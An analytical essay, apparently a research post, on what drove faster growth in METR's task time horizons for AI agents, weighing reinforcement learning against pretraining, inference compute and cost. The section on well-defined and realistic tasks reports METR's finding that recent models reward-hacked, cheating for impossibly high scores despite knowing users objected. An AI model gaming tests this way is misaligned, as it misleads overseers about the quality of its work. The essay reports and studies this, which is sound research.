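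The step from o1 to o3 is more informative about agentic RL. o1 had struggled to use tools in METR's tests, whereas OpenAI said it had used RL to teach o3 when and how to use them. On the RE-Bench research problems, the success rate rose from 7% to 40%. The 80% horizon rose from 6 to 20 minutes, which is 1.8 doublings, compared with 1.2 for the 50% horizon. Unlike R1, o3 became more reliable as well as better at hard problems. One would expect this from practice at acting over many steps, but OpenAI changed too much between the two models for the comparison to prove that such practice was the cause.

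Kimi K2 and K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, might have made a better pair, but the log of additions on METR's results page lists only K2 Thinking, so there is no K2 horizon to compare it with. Both models have a trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, and Willison (2025), in *Kimi K2 Thinking*, quotes Moonshot's statement that it built the newer one "starting with Kimi K2". Moonshot AI's *Introducing Kimi K2 Thinking* describes the newer model as an agent that can use tools 200 to 300 times in a row without human help. Moonshot had already used RL and agentic training for K2, however, so comparing the two would at best have measured the effect of adding more.

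METR described GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model from November 2025, as an incremental improvement on GPT-5, and found no changes to its architecture or training incentives that mattered for the risks under study. Its horizon was 2 hours 42 minutes, a quarter of a doubling above GPT-5's after three and a half months. METR considered the result on trend, and the interval, 75 to 350 minutes, is too wide for one small step between models to show a slowdown.

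### GPT-4.5

GPT-4.5 comes closest to testing pretraining alone. OpenAI (2025) described the model as its largest yet and as the next step in scaling up pretraining, which it contrasted with training models to reason. After pretraining, OpenAI used methods similar to those it used for GPT-4o, mainly training on example answers and RL from human ratings, along with some new techniques. GPT-4.5 therefore had RL, but not the large-scale RL on checkable problems that produced o1.

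METR estimated GPT-4.5's horizon at "around 30 minutes", according to the system card, the safety document OpenAI published with the model. METR had seven days with an earlier version of the model and ran what the card calls quick experiments, using a scaffold designed for o1. It found that the model's performance was between GPT-4o's and o1's.

The figure probably overstates GPT-4.5's horizon relative to those of the models on the TH1 chart. The card came out on 27 February 2025, between METR's reports on DeepSeek V3 and R1, and uses the same name for the tasks as those reports. V3 and R1 both had longer horizons on those tasks than on TH1. If GPT-4.5's horizon were shorter on TH1 by the same proportions, it would be about 17 to 23 minutes.

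| Estimate for late February 2025 | Horizon (minutes) |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, as published | about 30 |
| GPT-4.5, roughly converted to TH1 | 17 to 23 |
| Long-run rate, starting from GPT-4o | 26 |
| Long-run rate, starting from GPT-4 | 67 |
| o1, released 12 weeks earlier | 39 |

The gain in horizon from GPT-4o to GPT-4.5 roughly matched the long-run trend or fell slightly short of it, while the gain from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 fell far short. GPT-4.5 did about as well as DeepSeek-V3 on what were probably the same tasks, though DeepSeek almost certainly trained V3 with far less computation. o1's horizon was about twice GPT-4.5's converted horizon.

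GPT-4.5's result counts against larger pretraining as the main cause of the faster trend. If scale alone had been enough, GPT-4.5, OpenAI's largest model, should have been near the frontier, but OpenAI wrote that it was "not a frontier model". However, the result is only one rough measurement of an unfinished version. It also can't show whether a larger base model makes RL more effective, because OpenAI has not identified any reasoning model as built on GPT-4.5. Pretraining could contribute a lot to the horizons of later reasoning models even if it did little for GPT-4.5.

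### Claude 3.5 Sonnet

Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet does not fit a simple account in which reasoning models made horizons grow faster. The June 2024 version, released before o1-preview, had twice GPT-4o's horizon, and the October version had a horizon of 29 minutes, compared with 22 for o1-preview. Neither version had a separate mode for long reasoning, and Anthropic did not market them as reasoning models.

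From Claude 3 Opus in March 2024 to the October Sonnet, the horizon of Anthropic's best measured model doubled 2.2 times in 232 days, or once every 107 days. From GPT-4o to o1, OpenAI's doubled once every 98 days. The two companies improved at nearly the same rate in 2024, although only OpenAI had released a reasoning model. Kwa and colleagues broke down the success rates by source, and on the longest tasks the October Sonnet was ahead of both of OpenAI's early reasoning models:

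| Model | HCAST | RE-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 30% | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, June 2024 | 38% | 5% |
| o1-preview | 44% | 2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, October 2024 | 46% | 11% |
| o1 | 54% | 7% |

METR had put two to three engineer-weeks into the June Sonnet too, which may have helped it somewhat. But METR ran both Sonnets in the same basic scaffold as GPT-4o, so a change of scaffold doesn't explain the gain.

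RL could still explain this if Anthropic was already using it on programming and tool use. Anthropic advertised the October version for agentic coding and tool use, which is consistent with that, but it has not published how much RL it used for either version or on which tasks. Better pretraining data or better examples written by people could have had the same effect.

This uncertainty greatly affects any comparison of reasoning and non-reasoning models. In Epoch AI's two-line fit to the TH1 frontier, both Sonnets are in the non-reasoning group, which has a doubling time of 258 days, compared with 138 for the reasoning group. If we move the Sonnets to the reasoning group, assuming their gains came from RL, only GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o remain in the non-reasoning group. A line through those three has a doubling time of about 540 days, while the reasoning group's doubling time stays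 at about 140. The apparent speed-up from RL then rises from about 1.9 times to nearly 4 times, and it begins in June 2024 rather than September.

Three models are too few to make the 540-day figure reliable. But the label "reasoning model" describes how a model answers, which is an imperfect guide to how much RL it has had. If the Sonnets had a lot of RL, fits that use the label underestimate RL's effect. If they had little, horizons were already growing quickly without it, and RL is less important than the timing suggests. Anthropic could settle the question by disclosing how it trained them.

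### Horizons without written-out reasoning

Another way to look for the source of the gain is to prevent models from writing out their reasoning before they answer, which is called chain of thought (CoT). In *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026), Ward, Gould and Woodruff tested 14 models this way, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.5, on 43 benchmarks covering mathematics, coding, knowledge, tool use and some safety-related questions. They used prompts and restrictions on the output format to make the models answer immediately.

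They measured the difficulty of each question in two ways. The first was the time a person needs with a calculator, pencil and paper. They used measured times for some benchmarks, ran small trials for others, and used estimates from an AI model, Claude Opus 4.7, for the rest. The second was the fewest reasoning tokens that OpenAI's o3-mini used in any correct attempt out of eight. They dropped questions that o3-mini never answered correctly. Then they fitted the same kind of curve as METR.

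| Measure of difficulty | GPT-5.5's horizon | Doubling time (days) | 95% interval (days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human time | about 3 minutes | 373 | 167 to 691 |
| o3-mini's reasoning tokens | about 1,500 tokens | 437 | 341 to 571 |

Task horizons without written-out reasoning have doubled about once a year since 2019, roughly half as fast as METR's long-run trend. Ward and colleagues found that the two trends separate after GPT-4, and concluded that most of the improvement since then has come from written-out reasoning. The slower rate remained when they excluded any single model or used only questions with measured human times. Within individual subject areas, doubling times ranged from 246 to 387 days.

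The interval for the human-time result includes METR's long-run doubling time of 196 days, so this result on its own does not show that growth is slower without written-out reasoning. The token measure has a narrower interval, but Ward and colleagues did not model the uncertainty in the token counts. Doubling the tokens also does not necessarily raise difficulty by the same amount as doubling the human time. Most of the questions are quite unlike METR's tasks, in which an agent works in a computer environment for many steps.

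The study shows where the gain appears, but it can't isolate the effect of RL, because preventing a model from reasoning in writing does not undo its training. GPT-5.5 still had all of its RL when it answered immediately, so any improvement RL made to those answers is part of the slower trend. GPT-4 could also reason in writing when asked, without the RL that produced o1, and some of the gain from written reasoning comes from longer computation at run time. Reasoning models may also do worse when forced to answer immediately because they have had little practice at it, which would make the slower trend look slower than it is.

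Even so, the result makes it harder to explain the recent gains by pretraining alone. If larger or better pretraining had produced most of them, we would expect them to appear in immediate answers too.

### How reinforcement learning could lengthen horizons

Small improvements in reliability can produce large improvements in time horizon. Suppose that a task consists of n steps, that the agent makes a fatal mistake with probability e on each one, and that the steps are independent. Its chance of finishing is

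p = (1 − e)ⁿ

An agent's chance of completing a task falls to one half when the number of steps is about 0.69 divided by its rate of fatal mistakes per step, so halving that rate doubles the horizon. An agent that makes a fatal mistake on 2% of its steps can complete tasks of about 34 steps half the time, and one with a 1% rate can complete tasks of about 69 steps half the time.

Recovering from mistakes has the same effect. If the agent repairs a share r of its mistakes, the rate of fatal mistakes becomes e(1 − r). An agent that makes mistakes on 2% of steps has a horizon of about 69 steps if it repairs half of them, and about 350 if it repairs 90%.

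Agentic RL could plausibly improve both numbers. Pretraining text contains a lot of finished code but fewer complete records of someone making an error, noticing it and trying something else. Agentic RL lets the model practise recovering from its own errors. Kwa and colleagues' full breakdown of failed runs shows changes of this kind between GPT-4 and o1.

| Main cause of failure | GPT-4 (31 failures) | o1 (32 failures) |
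|---|---|---|
| Repeating an action that had failed | 12 | 2 |
| Giving up or submitting too early | 8 | 16 |
| Wrong reasoning or mental arithmetic | 6 | 7 |
| Poor plan or choice of tool | 4 | 6 |
| Other | 1 | 1 |

The clearest improvement is that o1 gets stuck less often. Wrong reasoning caused about the same share of failures in both models. This is perhaps surprising for a model trained to reason, but o1's failures came from harder tasks. Half of o1's failures came from giving up or submitting too early, often before it had looked at all the relevant code. METR could not tell whether o1 stopped early because the tasks were harder or because of a peculiarity of the model.

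Transcripts also show better tool use. GPT-3 could not reliably write a command in the required format, even after a reminder. GPT-4o could, but in one run it wrote a short program one line per command. On the same task, o1-preview consistently edited the file without trouble. An agent that uses tools better is less likely to make a mistake on each command, and it also needs fewer commands, so it has fewer chances to make one.

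Reasoning models can't account for all of this improvement. METR dates the better recovery from mistakes to GPT-4o, which came out before o1-preview. In one of its examples, the October Claude 3.5 Sonnet repeatedly damaged a file while trying to edit it, then rewrote the whole file correctly. Developers had evidently found a way to teach recovery before they released reasoning models, through either RL on agentic tasks or other training.

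The DeepSeek models suggest that neither good pretraining nor reasoning RL is enough for long tasks. METR found that V3 could program well but sometimes repeated the same failed action many times, as GPT-4 had, and seemed to default to acting as a chatbot. R1 reasoned better but still recovered badly from failures. These are impressions from transcripts, not controlled measurements, but they fit the small difference between the two models' horizons. They suggest that the models needed practice at taking actions more than they needed long reasoning itself.

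The calculation with independent steps also leaves out much of what makes a long task hard. On METR's typical curve, an agent succeeds on 77% of tasks a quarter as long as its horizon and 23% of tasks four times as long. A constant error rate would give 84% and 6%, a much steeper decline. GPT-5 also had mixed results on only about a third of the tasks close to its horizon, whereas an agent that failed mostly through random slips would have mixed results on nearly all of them. The tasks GPT-5 always failed probably required something it could not do, however carefully it worked.

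So RL would have to teach new skills as well as reduce careless errors. METR compared newer models with GPT-4 and earlier models, and found that the types of task with the most improvement included training machine learning models, reverse-engineering compiled programs and cybersecurity contests. Developers can train models on all of these with automatic scoring, which would fit an RL explanation. But pretraining on more technical text could also have taught models part of the necessary knowledge, and the transcripts can't be used to separate the two effects.

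Some weaknesses remained in every model METR examined for its 2025 paper. Agents did badly when they had no test or other clear feedback on whether a solution was right. They also tended to guess rather than look for information. One security task required opening a file in an unknown text encoding, and even the best models tried one encoding after another. METR never saw an agent run the standard command that would have identified the encoding.

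## Tasks compared by how easily success can be checked

If RL on automatically checked tasks made horizons grow faster, growth should have sped up most in fields like programming and mathematics, and least in work that only people can judge, such as choosing a research question.

The prediction is about a change in growth, so testing it requires growth rates for both kinds of work before and after large-scale RL. Suppose horizons on checkable work went from doubling every seven months to every four, or from 1.7 to 3.0 doublings per year. If horizons on hard-to-check work kept doubling every seven months, the gain of 1.3 doublings per year would be specific to checkable work, as the RL explanation predicts. If both kinds of work gained 1.3, a general cause, such as better pretraining, would look more likely.

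An equal speed-up on checkable and hard-to-check tasks would not rule out RL as the cause, because skills learned on checkable tasks might carry over to other work. *AI in 2025*, a review of that year's progress, judged that after two years of attempts it was still unclear whether they do. It described xAI's Grok 4 as a major test of scaling up RL, with excellent benchmark scores but the most uneven abilities of any model. A speed-up confined to checkable tasks would not prove that RL was the cause, since developers may also have aimed their pretraining data and tools at programming. The strongest evidence against RL would be an equal speed-up on both kinds of task, along with evidence that RL skills do not carry over. A checkable field that never sped up would count against RL only if developers had trained for it, so the steady trend on WeirdML is weak evidence against it.

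### METR's study of other domains

METR published the broadest comparison in July 2025. It used public scores on nine existing benchmarks for which it could estimate how long the tasks take people, and ran no new experiments. Where it had scores for single tasks, or for easy, medium and hard groups, it fitted both the horizon and the steepness of the curve. Many leaderboards give only one overall percentage, which is not enough to estimate both. For those, METR assumed a steepness b of 0.6, the average on its own tasks, and found the horizon that would produce the published score. It also adjusted for lucky guesses on multiple-choice questions.

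The assumed steepness, b, strongly affects the estimated growth rate. Suppose every task in a benchmark takes a person 10 minutes, and the best score rises from 50% to 90%. With b = 0.6, the horizon rises from 10 minutes to about 126, or 3.7 doublings. With b = 1.2, it rises only to 36 minutes, or 1.8 doublings, so the doubling time is twice as long. METR found this error in LiveCodeBench, where the true curve is much steeper than 0.6, so the shortcut made growth look too fast.

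Many of the human times are also rough. Thomas Kwa timed himself on competition problems from the MATH benchmark, getting 24 of 28 right. He assumed that easy, medium and hard LiveCodeBench problems take 8, 20 and 40 minutes, based on his own practice for job interviews. For Tesla's self-driving software, METR counted an hour of driving without a disengagement as success on a one-hour task. If failures come at a constant rate, the 50% horizon is the average time between them multiplied by the natural logarithm of 2, so a car that averages 100 minutes between disengagements has a horizon of about 69 minutes.

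Across the benchmarks, the median doubling time was about four months, with a range of 2.5 to 17 months. Tesla's software was the slowest, though the text of the study gives its rate as 0.6 doublings per year, which is a doubling time of about 20 months rather than 17.

| Domain | Benchmarks | Frontier horizon in 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software, mathematics and science questions | METR's tasks, LiveCodeBench, MATH, Mock AIME, GPQA Diamond | 50 to 200 minutes or more | 2 to 6 months |
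| Computer use | OSWorld, WebArena | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar |
| Self-driving | Tesla FSD | Not comparable | About 20 months |

METR left video questions out of the main comparison because a video's length is a poor guide to how hard its questions are. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 82% of questions correctly on videos under two minutes and still answered 67% correctly on videos of 30 to 60 minutes.

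These results fit the RL prediction only loosely. Horizons on Mock AIME, a mathematics contest with whole-number answers that are very easy to check, doubled about every three months. But a program can also check whether an agent has completed a task on a website, and horizons on those tasks were only a minute or two. METR suspected that poor tools were the cause. OSWorld reports inaccurate mouse clicks in more than 75% of the failures sampled, often after the model had planned the right steps.

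Computer use has improved a lot since then. VentureBeat's *Frontier models are failing one in three production attempts*, reporting on work by Stanford researchers, gives WebArena success rates of 15% in 2023 and 74.3% in early 2026. By METR's shortcut, with every task treated as equally long, that is 4.7 doublings of the task horizon, or one every six to eight months. This estimate is crude, but it doesn't suggest that every checkable task improves as fast as programming.

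The self-driving result is weak evidence that progress is slower when success is hard to check. Tesla's system also differs from a language model in its design, its training and the consequences of its mistakes, and any of these could explain the slow progress. METR also thought that Waymo, which does not publish the necessary data, was probably far ahead of Tesla. If so, the trend does not follow the best system.

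A larger problem is that almost everything in the study has an automatic score, so it mostly compares checkable tasks with other checkable tasks. METR did not know whether real work lags behind benchmarks by a constant factor or improves at a different rate. It also gave a single growth rate for most benchmarks and did not compare the rates before and after reasoning models. The study is good evidence that METR's four-month doubling time was not unusual among benchmarks in 2025, but it hardly tests whether RL caused that pace.

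### Well-defined and realistic tasks

After METR evaluated o3 in April 2025, one of its researchers guessed that horizons would double every three to four months on well-defined tasks, which developers can use for RL, while ability on more realistic tasks would stay on the seven-month trend. This is essentially the RL prediction. The researcher expected the difference to end eventually, perhaps when developers learned to apply RL to realistic work or when the returns from RL diminished.

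One of the three reasons for the guess was that, in the researcher's daily work, the gap was growing between what models could do on well-defined tasks and how much they helped with METR's own code. This is direct experience of the right kind of work, but it is one person's impression. Another reason was that a four-month doubling time was faster than progress in most other domains. METR's July study weakened that reason, at least for benchmarks, by finding a median doubling time of about four months.

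The remaining support was reward hacking. In June 2025, METR reported increasingly clear cases of recent models cheating on its tasks to get impossibly high scores. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) adds that the models cheated despite knowing that users did not want this. If RL taught them to cheat, which is no use in realistic work, then some of what RL teaches does not carry over to such work. But the cheating cannot show how much RL lengthened horizons, because METR rescores such runs and a model that cheats may also have become much better at programming.

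*Exploring the capabilities spike with METR's time horizon* analyzed METR's transcripts to investigate more directly why agents are so much better at some tasks than others. It tested several explanations and found little or no support for any of them, which its author attributed mainly to the limits of the method and the dataset. An effect of checkability is hard to detect in METR's suite because a program can score every task in it.

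### Automatic tests and human review

A program and a person can also score the same piece of work. METR gave an AI agent a small set of software tasks from a trial in which experienced open-source developers worked on their own projects. It reports that the agent's code often passed all the tests but very rarely passed manual review. METR also says on its results page that performance drops substantially under "holistic" scoring, which judges the work as a whole.

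Similar gaps have appeared on SWE-bench, where maintainers would not accept many of the changes that pass the tests, according to a METR finding cited in *Three years of progress in 500 lines of code*. VentureBeat reports that the best scores on SWE-bench Verified rose from 60% to nearly 100% in one year. Useful output rose as quickly as the scores if the share of passing changes that maintainers would accept stayed the same, but more slowly if that share fell because models were learning to satisfy tests and little else. A comparison at one date can't show which happened. *Three years of progress in 500 lines of code* also separates current ability from improvement on hard-to-check tasks in general. It notes some agreement that language models are bad at these tasks, but treats whether they are improving as an open question.

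Transformer's *Against the METR graph* points out that no model in METR's original paper succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half of the tasks, counting only those that take a person at least a minute. It argues that this graph should have been METR's main result, because messier tasks are closer to real work. That is a fair argument about the level of ability, which critics of METR sometimes confuse with its growth. Kwa and colleagues found that success rates had risen at a similar pace on the messier and cleaner halves. This is only weak evidence against the RL prediction, because their data ended in early 2025 and even the messy tasks were scored automatically.

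### Agents doing research at OpenAI

OpenAI has published figures on its own researchers' use of coding agents, which is closer to real work than any benchmark. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), the share of tasks that agents finished without human help rose sharply between March and October 2026.

| Estimated human effort | Success in March | Success in October |
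|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

These figures come from OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, published on 18 November 2026. OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed which tasks they gave to agents, so the rise does not measure a change in ability alone. The success rate could rise without any change in the models if researchers learned what agents are good at and delegated more of it. It could also understate the improvement if researchers came to trust agents and gave them harder problems.

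Agents must also work without help, so one that gets stuck once and finishes after a hint counts as a failure here, even though it is quite useful. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in OpenAI's September report had needed at least one intervention.

Applying METR's curve to these percentages gives a rough growth rate. The calculation below treats the two groups as tasks of 2.8 and 5.7 hours, the midpoints on a logarithmic scale. One version keeps METR's usual steepness of 0.6, and the other fits the steepness separately for each month from two points, the minimum needed.

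| Steepness | 50% horizon, March to October | Doubling time | 80% horizon, March to October | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 in both months | 40 to 153 minutes | 3.6 months | 8 to 31 minutes | 3.6 months |
| Fitted to each month (0.69, then 0.46) | 51 to 133 minutes | 5.0 months | 13 to 16 minutes | 19 months |

At 50% success, agents' horizons on OpenAI's internal work doubled every 3.6 to 5 months, close to the pace on METR's tasks. If the seven-month trend still held for realistic work, the 50% horizon would have doubled only once between March and October. The faster growth is evidence against a sharp difference between progress on benchmarks and on real work, although part of it could come from a change in what researchers delegated.

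This evidence counts less strongly against RL as the cause. Much of AI research is programming, which developers can use for RL, and OpenAI can train its models for the work its staff do. Success rates for particular activities also don't obviously rise with ease of checking. EconoTimes reports that from August to mid-October, agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but at only 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models for users. Yet a program can test such code for correctness and speed. The activities probably also differ in difficulty, so the comparison shows only that other things can matter more than ease of checking.

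### Naam's argument that real work lags behind

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam (2026) draws a much more pessimistic conclusion from the same OpenAI report and from data published by Google. He compares the companies' internal 80% horizons with benchmark horizons, which he estimates using a conversion from a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index to a METR horizon. For the same models, the benchmark horizons are 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's. For the best model available on 1 September 2026, the conversion gives 26.7 hours, which is 133 times his central estimate for OpenAI (about 12 minutes) and 177 times his estimate for Google (about 9 minutes).

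Real work is evidently harder for agents than benchmark tasks. Newsroom America reports that OpenAI also found its models weaker on tasks from its employees than on METR's original suite. The size of the gap Naam reports is much less certain, because the benchmark figure of 26.7 hours is an extrapolation well beyond the 16 hours up to which METR trusts its TH1.1 tasks.

Part of the gap may also arise because METR and OpenAI time different people. METR counts the time newcomers to the code need, and on METR's own code they took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers. If OpenAI's estimates refer to researchers who know the code, a task it rates at two hours could take 10 to 36 hours by METR's standard. That would reduce a 33-fold gap to between two- and seven-fold.

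In his replies to critics, Naam also takes up the objection that some real tasks are impossible. Suppose 15% of the tasks researchers assign can't be completed by anyone, because the instructions are wrong or the idea doesn't work. To succeed on 80% of all tasks, an agent would then have to succeed on 94% of the possible ones. With b = 0.6, that makes its 80% horizon about five times shorter. If more than 20% were impossible, it could not reach 80% at any task length.

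None of these objections eliminates the gap, but a gap of any size is compatible with equal growth. If real-world horizons are always 33 times shorter than benchmark horizons, both double at the same rate, and real-world horizons are five doublings behind, or about a year and a half at 3.6 months per doubling. If RL on checkable tasks had sped up growth only on benchmarks, the ratio would keep growing.

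Naam argues that it is growing. He estimates that OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than METR's trend or AI 2027, a widely read scenario of very rapid progress, would imply. This is the right kind of evidence, but it covers only four months and depends on the choice of 80% success. In the calculation from OpenAI's two groups of tasks, the 80% horizon doubles every 19 months if the curve became flatter and every 3.6 months if its steepness stayed the same. The 50% horizon grows substantially in both cases.

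A flatter curve would mean that agents improved more on long tasks than on short ones. This could happen if researchers kept the easy short tasks for older tools, or if a fixed share of tasks was impossible, which would limit success most visibly on short tasks. It could also happen if agents were still unreliable at simple work while taking on harder problems. Comparing success rates on tasks of a few minutes, with the same mix of work in both months, would help distinguish these explanations.

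The largest gap in the evidence is still for work with no objective test, because METR's ratings of evaluation design do not provide a growth rate.

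## Inference compute, pretraining and tools as other explanations

In 2024 and 2025, developers changed the amount of RL, but they also let models compute for longer on each task, worked on pretraining data, built better agent software, spent more money and released models more often. Any of these changes could lengthen horizons, but to explain the faster trend, it must have added growth beyond the long-run rate. On TH1.1, horizons grew by 1.5 doublings more than they would have at that rate between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5, or 3.1 more if we count from GPT-4o, at the end of the slow period.

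### Longer reasoning

Inference compute is the most plausible alternative explanation to RL because it rose sharply with the first reasoning models. In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (2025), Toby Ord tried to separate the two effects by comparing Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a reasoning model, with the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which he assumed was its starting point. Users can set how long Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasons, so Ord could plot its scores against the number of tokens it generated and read off its score at the length the older model used. He attributes the gap between the two models at that length to RL, and the rest of the gain to longer reasoning.

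| Benchmark | Gain at equal length (percentage points) | Gain from longer reasoning (percentage points) | Share from longer reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 4 | 45 | 92% |

Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI had earlier tested the newer model with its reasoning mode off and attributed about half of its improvement over the older model to inference compute. But even with reasoning off, the newer model's answers were about twice as long as the older model's, and Ord counts that extra length as inference compute too.

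This comparison uses equal inference budgets, which is rare, but it covers exam questions in mathematics and science rather than long tasks with tools. It also leaves out any RL that the October Sonnet had already received, which would make RL's share look too small. Ord points out that if Claude 3.7 Sonnet had an improved base model, RL's share would look too large.

A harder problem is that RL and inference compute depend on each other. RL teaches a model to make good use of long reasoning, so inference compute is partly the route by which RL works, but whoever runs the model also chooses how much to use. Separating the two effects would require testing a model with and without RL, each on a small and a large token budget. Ord has three of those four results. On MATH level 5, RL adds 6 points with short reasoning and 34 with long reasoning. The missing result is the older model's score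 with 30 times as many tokens, the most that Claude 3.7 Sonnet could use productively.

If the older model would gain nothing from the extra tokens, all 34 points depend on RL, even though 28 of them also depend on longer reasoning. If it would gain 28 points, the extra tokens are a separate cause and RL accounts for only 6. The first case seems closer to the truth, because older models tend to stop improving at fairly small budgets. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) also says that models have become better at turning extra computation into better results, and that tests with small budgets can miss this ability.

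METR's data on its own tasks come close to such a test. It has plotted the horizon each model reaches within a given number of tokens, counting unfinished runs as failures. Ord observes in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (2025) that o1 does better on this chart than o3 and GPT-5 at small budgets, although the latter two have much longer horizons when they can use more tokens. One would expect this if additional RL mainly helped models make progress over long runs. However, METR warns that differences in scaffolds and interfaces can make direct comparisons of token use misleading, and the three models may also differ in pretraining. Nobody seems to have published the full comparison on METR's tasks.

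In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord estimates that matching the gain from 100 times more inference compute typically takes 10,000 times more RL compute. RL could still bring large gains in 2025 because developers had started with so little RL compute. Epoch AI replied that there is little data on RL scaling and that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls fast.

### What agents cost compared with people

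If longer horizons came from spending ever more on each task, agents should have become more expensive relative to people. Ord tested this with a METR chart of each agent's horizon at different costs. He divided cost by horizon to get what an agent cost for work that would take a person an hour. A human software engineer cost about $120 per hour. Grok 4 cost $0.40 per hour at its most efficient and $13 per hour where its performance started to level off. GPT-5 cost about $13 per hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 on two-hour tasks, while o3 reached $350 at its full horizon of an hour and a half.

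Ord took these figures as "moderate evidence" that hourly costs were rising exponentially and that unsustainable spending was driving part of METR's trend. He cautioned that METR had estimated the costs of OpenAI's models from o1's prices, so the true costs could be several times lower.

His GPT-5 figures also show that lengthening a horizon through spending alone is expensive. The cost per task rises from about $10 to $240 while the horizon grows from 45 minutes to two hours, so each doubling takes roughly ten times the money. An error in the price per token would not change this ratio. At that rate, a 30-fold increase in spending buys about 1.5 doublings. That would match the excess growth since GPT-4 but only half of the 3.1 excess doublings since GPT-4o, which would take more than a thousandfold increase. This is a rough calculation from one model's curve, and extra spending might not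 have lengthened an older model's horizon at all.

In Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, Ryan Greenblatt objected to Ord's reading. A person needs about twice the hours for a task twice as long, so an agent that uses twice the tokens on it still costs the same fraction of what the person would. Greenblatt reserves "inference scaling" for gains that come from increasing that fraction. Those gains run out when the agent becomes more expensive than the person it would replace, whereas an agent that completes longer tasks at the same fraction can keep improving without reaching that limit.

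He suspected that most progress in 2025 came without AI costing a larger fraction of what a human would cost for the same work, with exceptions such as the advances behind gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad. His reply explains what to measure but includes no measurements, and its graphs use invented data to illustrate the idea.

Another analyst compared AI and human costs using METR's published runs, multiplying token counts by list prices and dividing by the human cost of each task. Recent frontier models completed tasks near their 50% horizons for roughly 3% of the human cost, and this fraction had not risen as horizons grew. The analyst also recalculated horizons while counting only successes that cost less than a fixed fraction of the human cost. Horizons since 2024 doubled every 3.0 to 3.3 months, both with no cap on cost and with caps as low as one thirty-second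 of the human cost ($3.75 per hour at Ord's human rate).

The result differs from Ord's because he divided the budget needed to reach a horizon by that horizon. The budget must also cover much longer tasks, since successes on them lengthen the fitted horizon. GPT-5's successful runs on tasks of one to two hours cost a median of $1.29, but Ord's method requires a budget of more than $10 to reach a horizon in that range.

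The capped horizons are good evidence against the idea that the recent trend came from spending a growing share of human cost on model runs. They are less informative about the role of computation itself. If token prices fell, models could have used more tokens for the same money, so long reasoning could account for much of a model's horizon even if it remained cheap. The runs also came from different scaffolds, and the successful ones may be unusually cheap for their length.

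### METR's token budgets

METR raised its token limits as newer models came out, which could itself have steepened the trend. The limit per attempt was 2 million tokens for DeepSeek-V3, 8 million for DeepSeek-R1 and Opus 4.5, 16 million for GPT-5 and 32 million for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

The higher token limits seem to have made little difference. METR set the 32 million token limit because OpenAI's interface made the scaffold use more tokens for each action, and METR found only modest gains beyond 5 million. In February, METR (2026) raised Opus 4.5's limit from 8 million to 32 million tokens in another scaffold, and the model's horizon barely changed.

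METR aims to give each model enough tokens for its performance to level off. If a reasoning model uses more tokens, that is largely because it learned to in training, so inference compute looks more like a means by which RL lengthens horizons than a separate cause. If the token limit is too low for the newest models, METR underestimates their horizons, and the true trend is steeper than the measured one.

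In *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, Daniel Filan asked Rein, a METR researcher, in September 2025 whether rising costs explained the trend. Rein replied that a run limited to 8 million tokens was at least ten times cheaper than paying an expert to do one of the longer tasks. He said METR was therefore not very worried about cost, though he expected long tasks to become expensive as models learned to use more computation. He had no exact figures, and his answer was about the level of cost, so it doesn't show whether higher spending contributed to the growth.

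A later METR experiment shows more directly that spending more does little for a weaker model. In July, METR (2026) introduced the "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an agent and a person make equal progress on a problem. Agents usually do better than people on small budgets and worse on large ones. METR tested this on the NanoGPT Speedrun, where an agent can keep paying for more experiments. METR checked the apparent gains of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 in expensive runs and found that they were noise. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made real improvements, and METR estimated expenditure horizons between zero and $3,000 across its runs.

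More spending did not bring the older models up to the level of the newer ones. Possible reasons include better RL, better pretraining and training on the contest itself, which was public. METR could not tell whether OpenAI and Anthropic had trained their models on it.

### Pretraining, data and training methods

Steady growth in training compute cannot by itself explain a speed-up in horizon growth. By one estimate, the compute used to train frontier models has grown three- to fourfold a year, close to the 3.6-fold yearly growth in horizons on the long-run trend. If horizons rise in proportion to training compute, that compute would have to grow 6.9-fold a year for horizons to double every 131 days, and 17-fold a year for them to double every 89 days.

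There is no public evidence of such a jump in 2024. Ord believes growth in pretraining compute stalled, which on its own should have slowed the growth of horizons. GPT-4.5's disappointing horizon is also evidence against scale as the cause.

OpenAI assured METR that the results for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max were consistent with trends in "effective training compute", which usually means computation adjusted for better training methods. This fits a steadier account of progress, but METR did not verify the claim, which covers only one model, and OpenAI's measure may include RL.

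Total training compute is a poor indicator of RL's effect because RL could change a model's training greatly without an unusual rise in the total. Ord notes that RL used so little compute at first that developers could scale it up 10 or 100 times before doubling the total. If RL used 1% as much compute as pretraining, for example, a hundredfold increase would raise the total from 1.01 to 2 times the pretraining compute.

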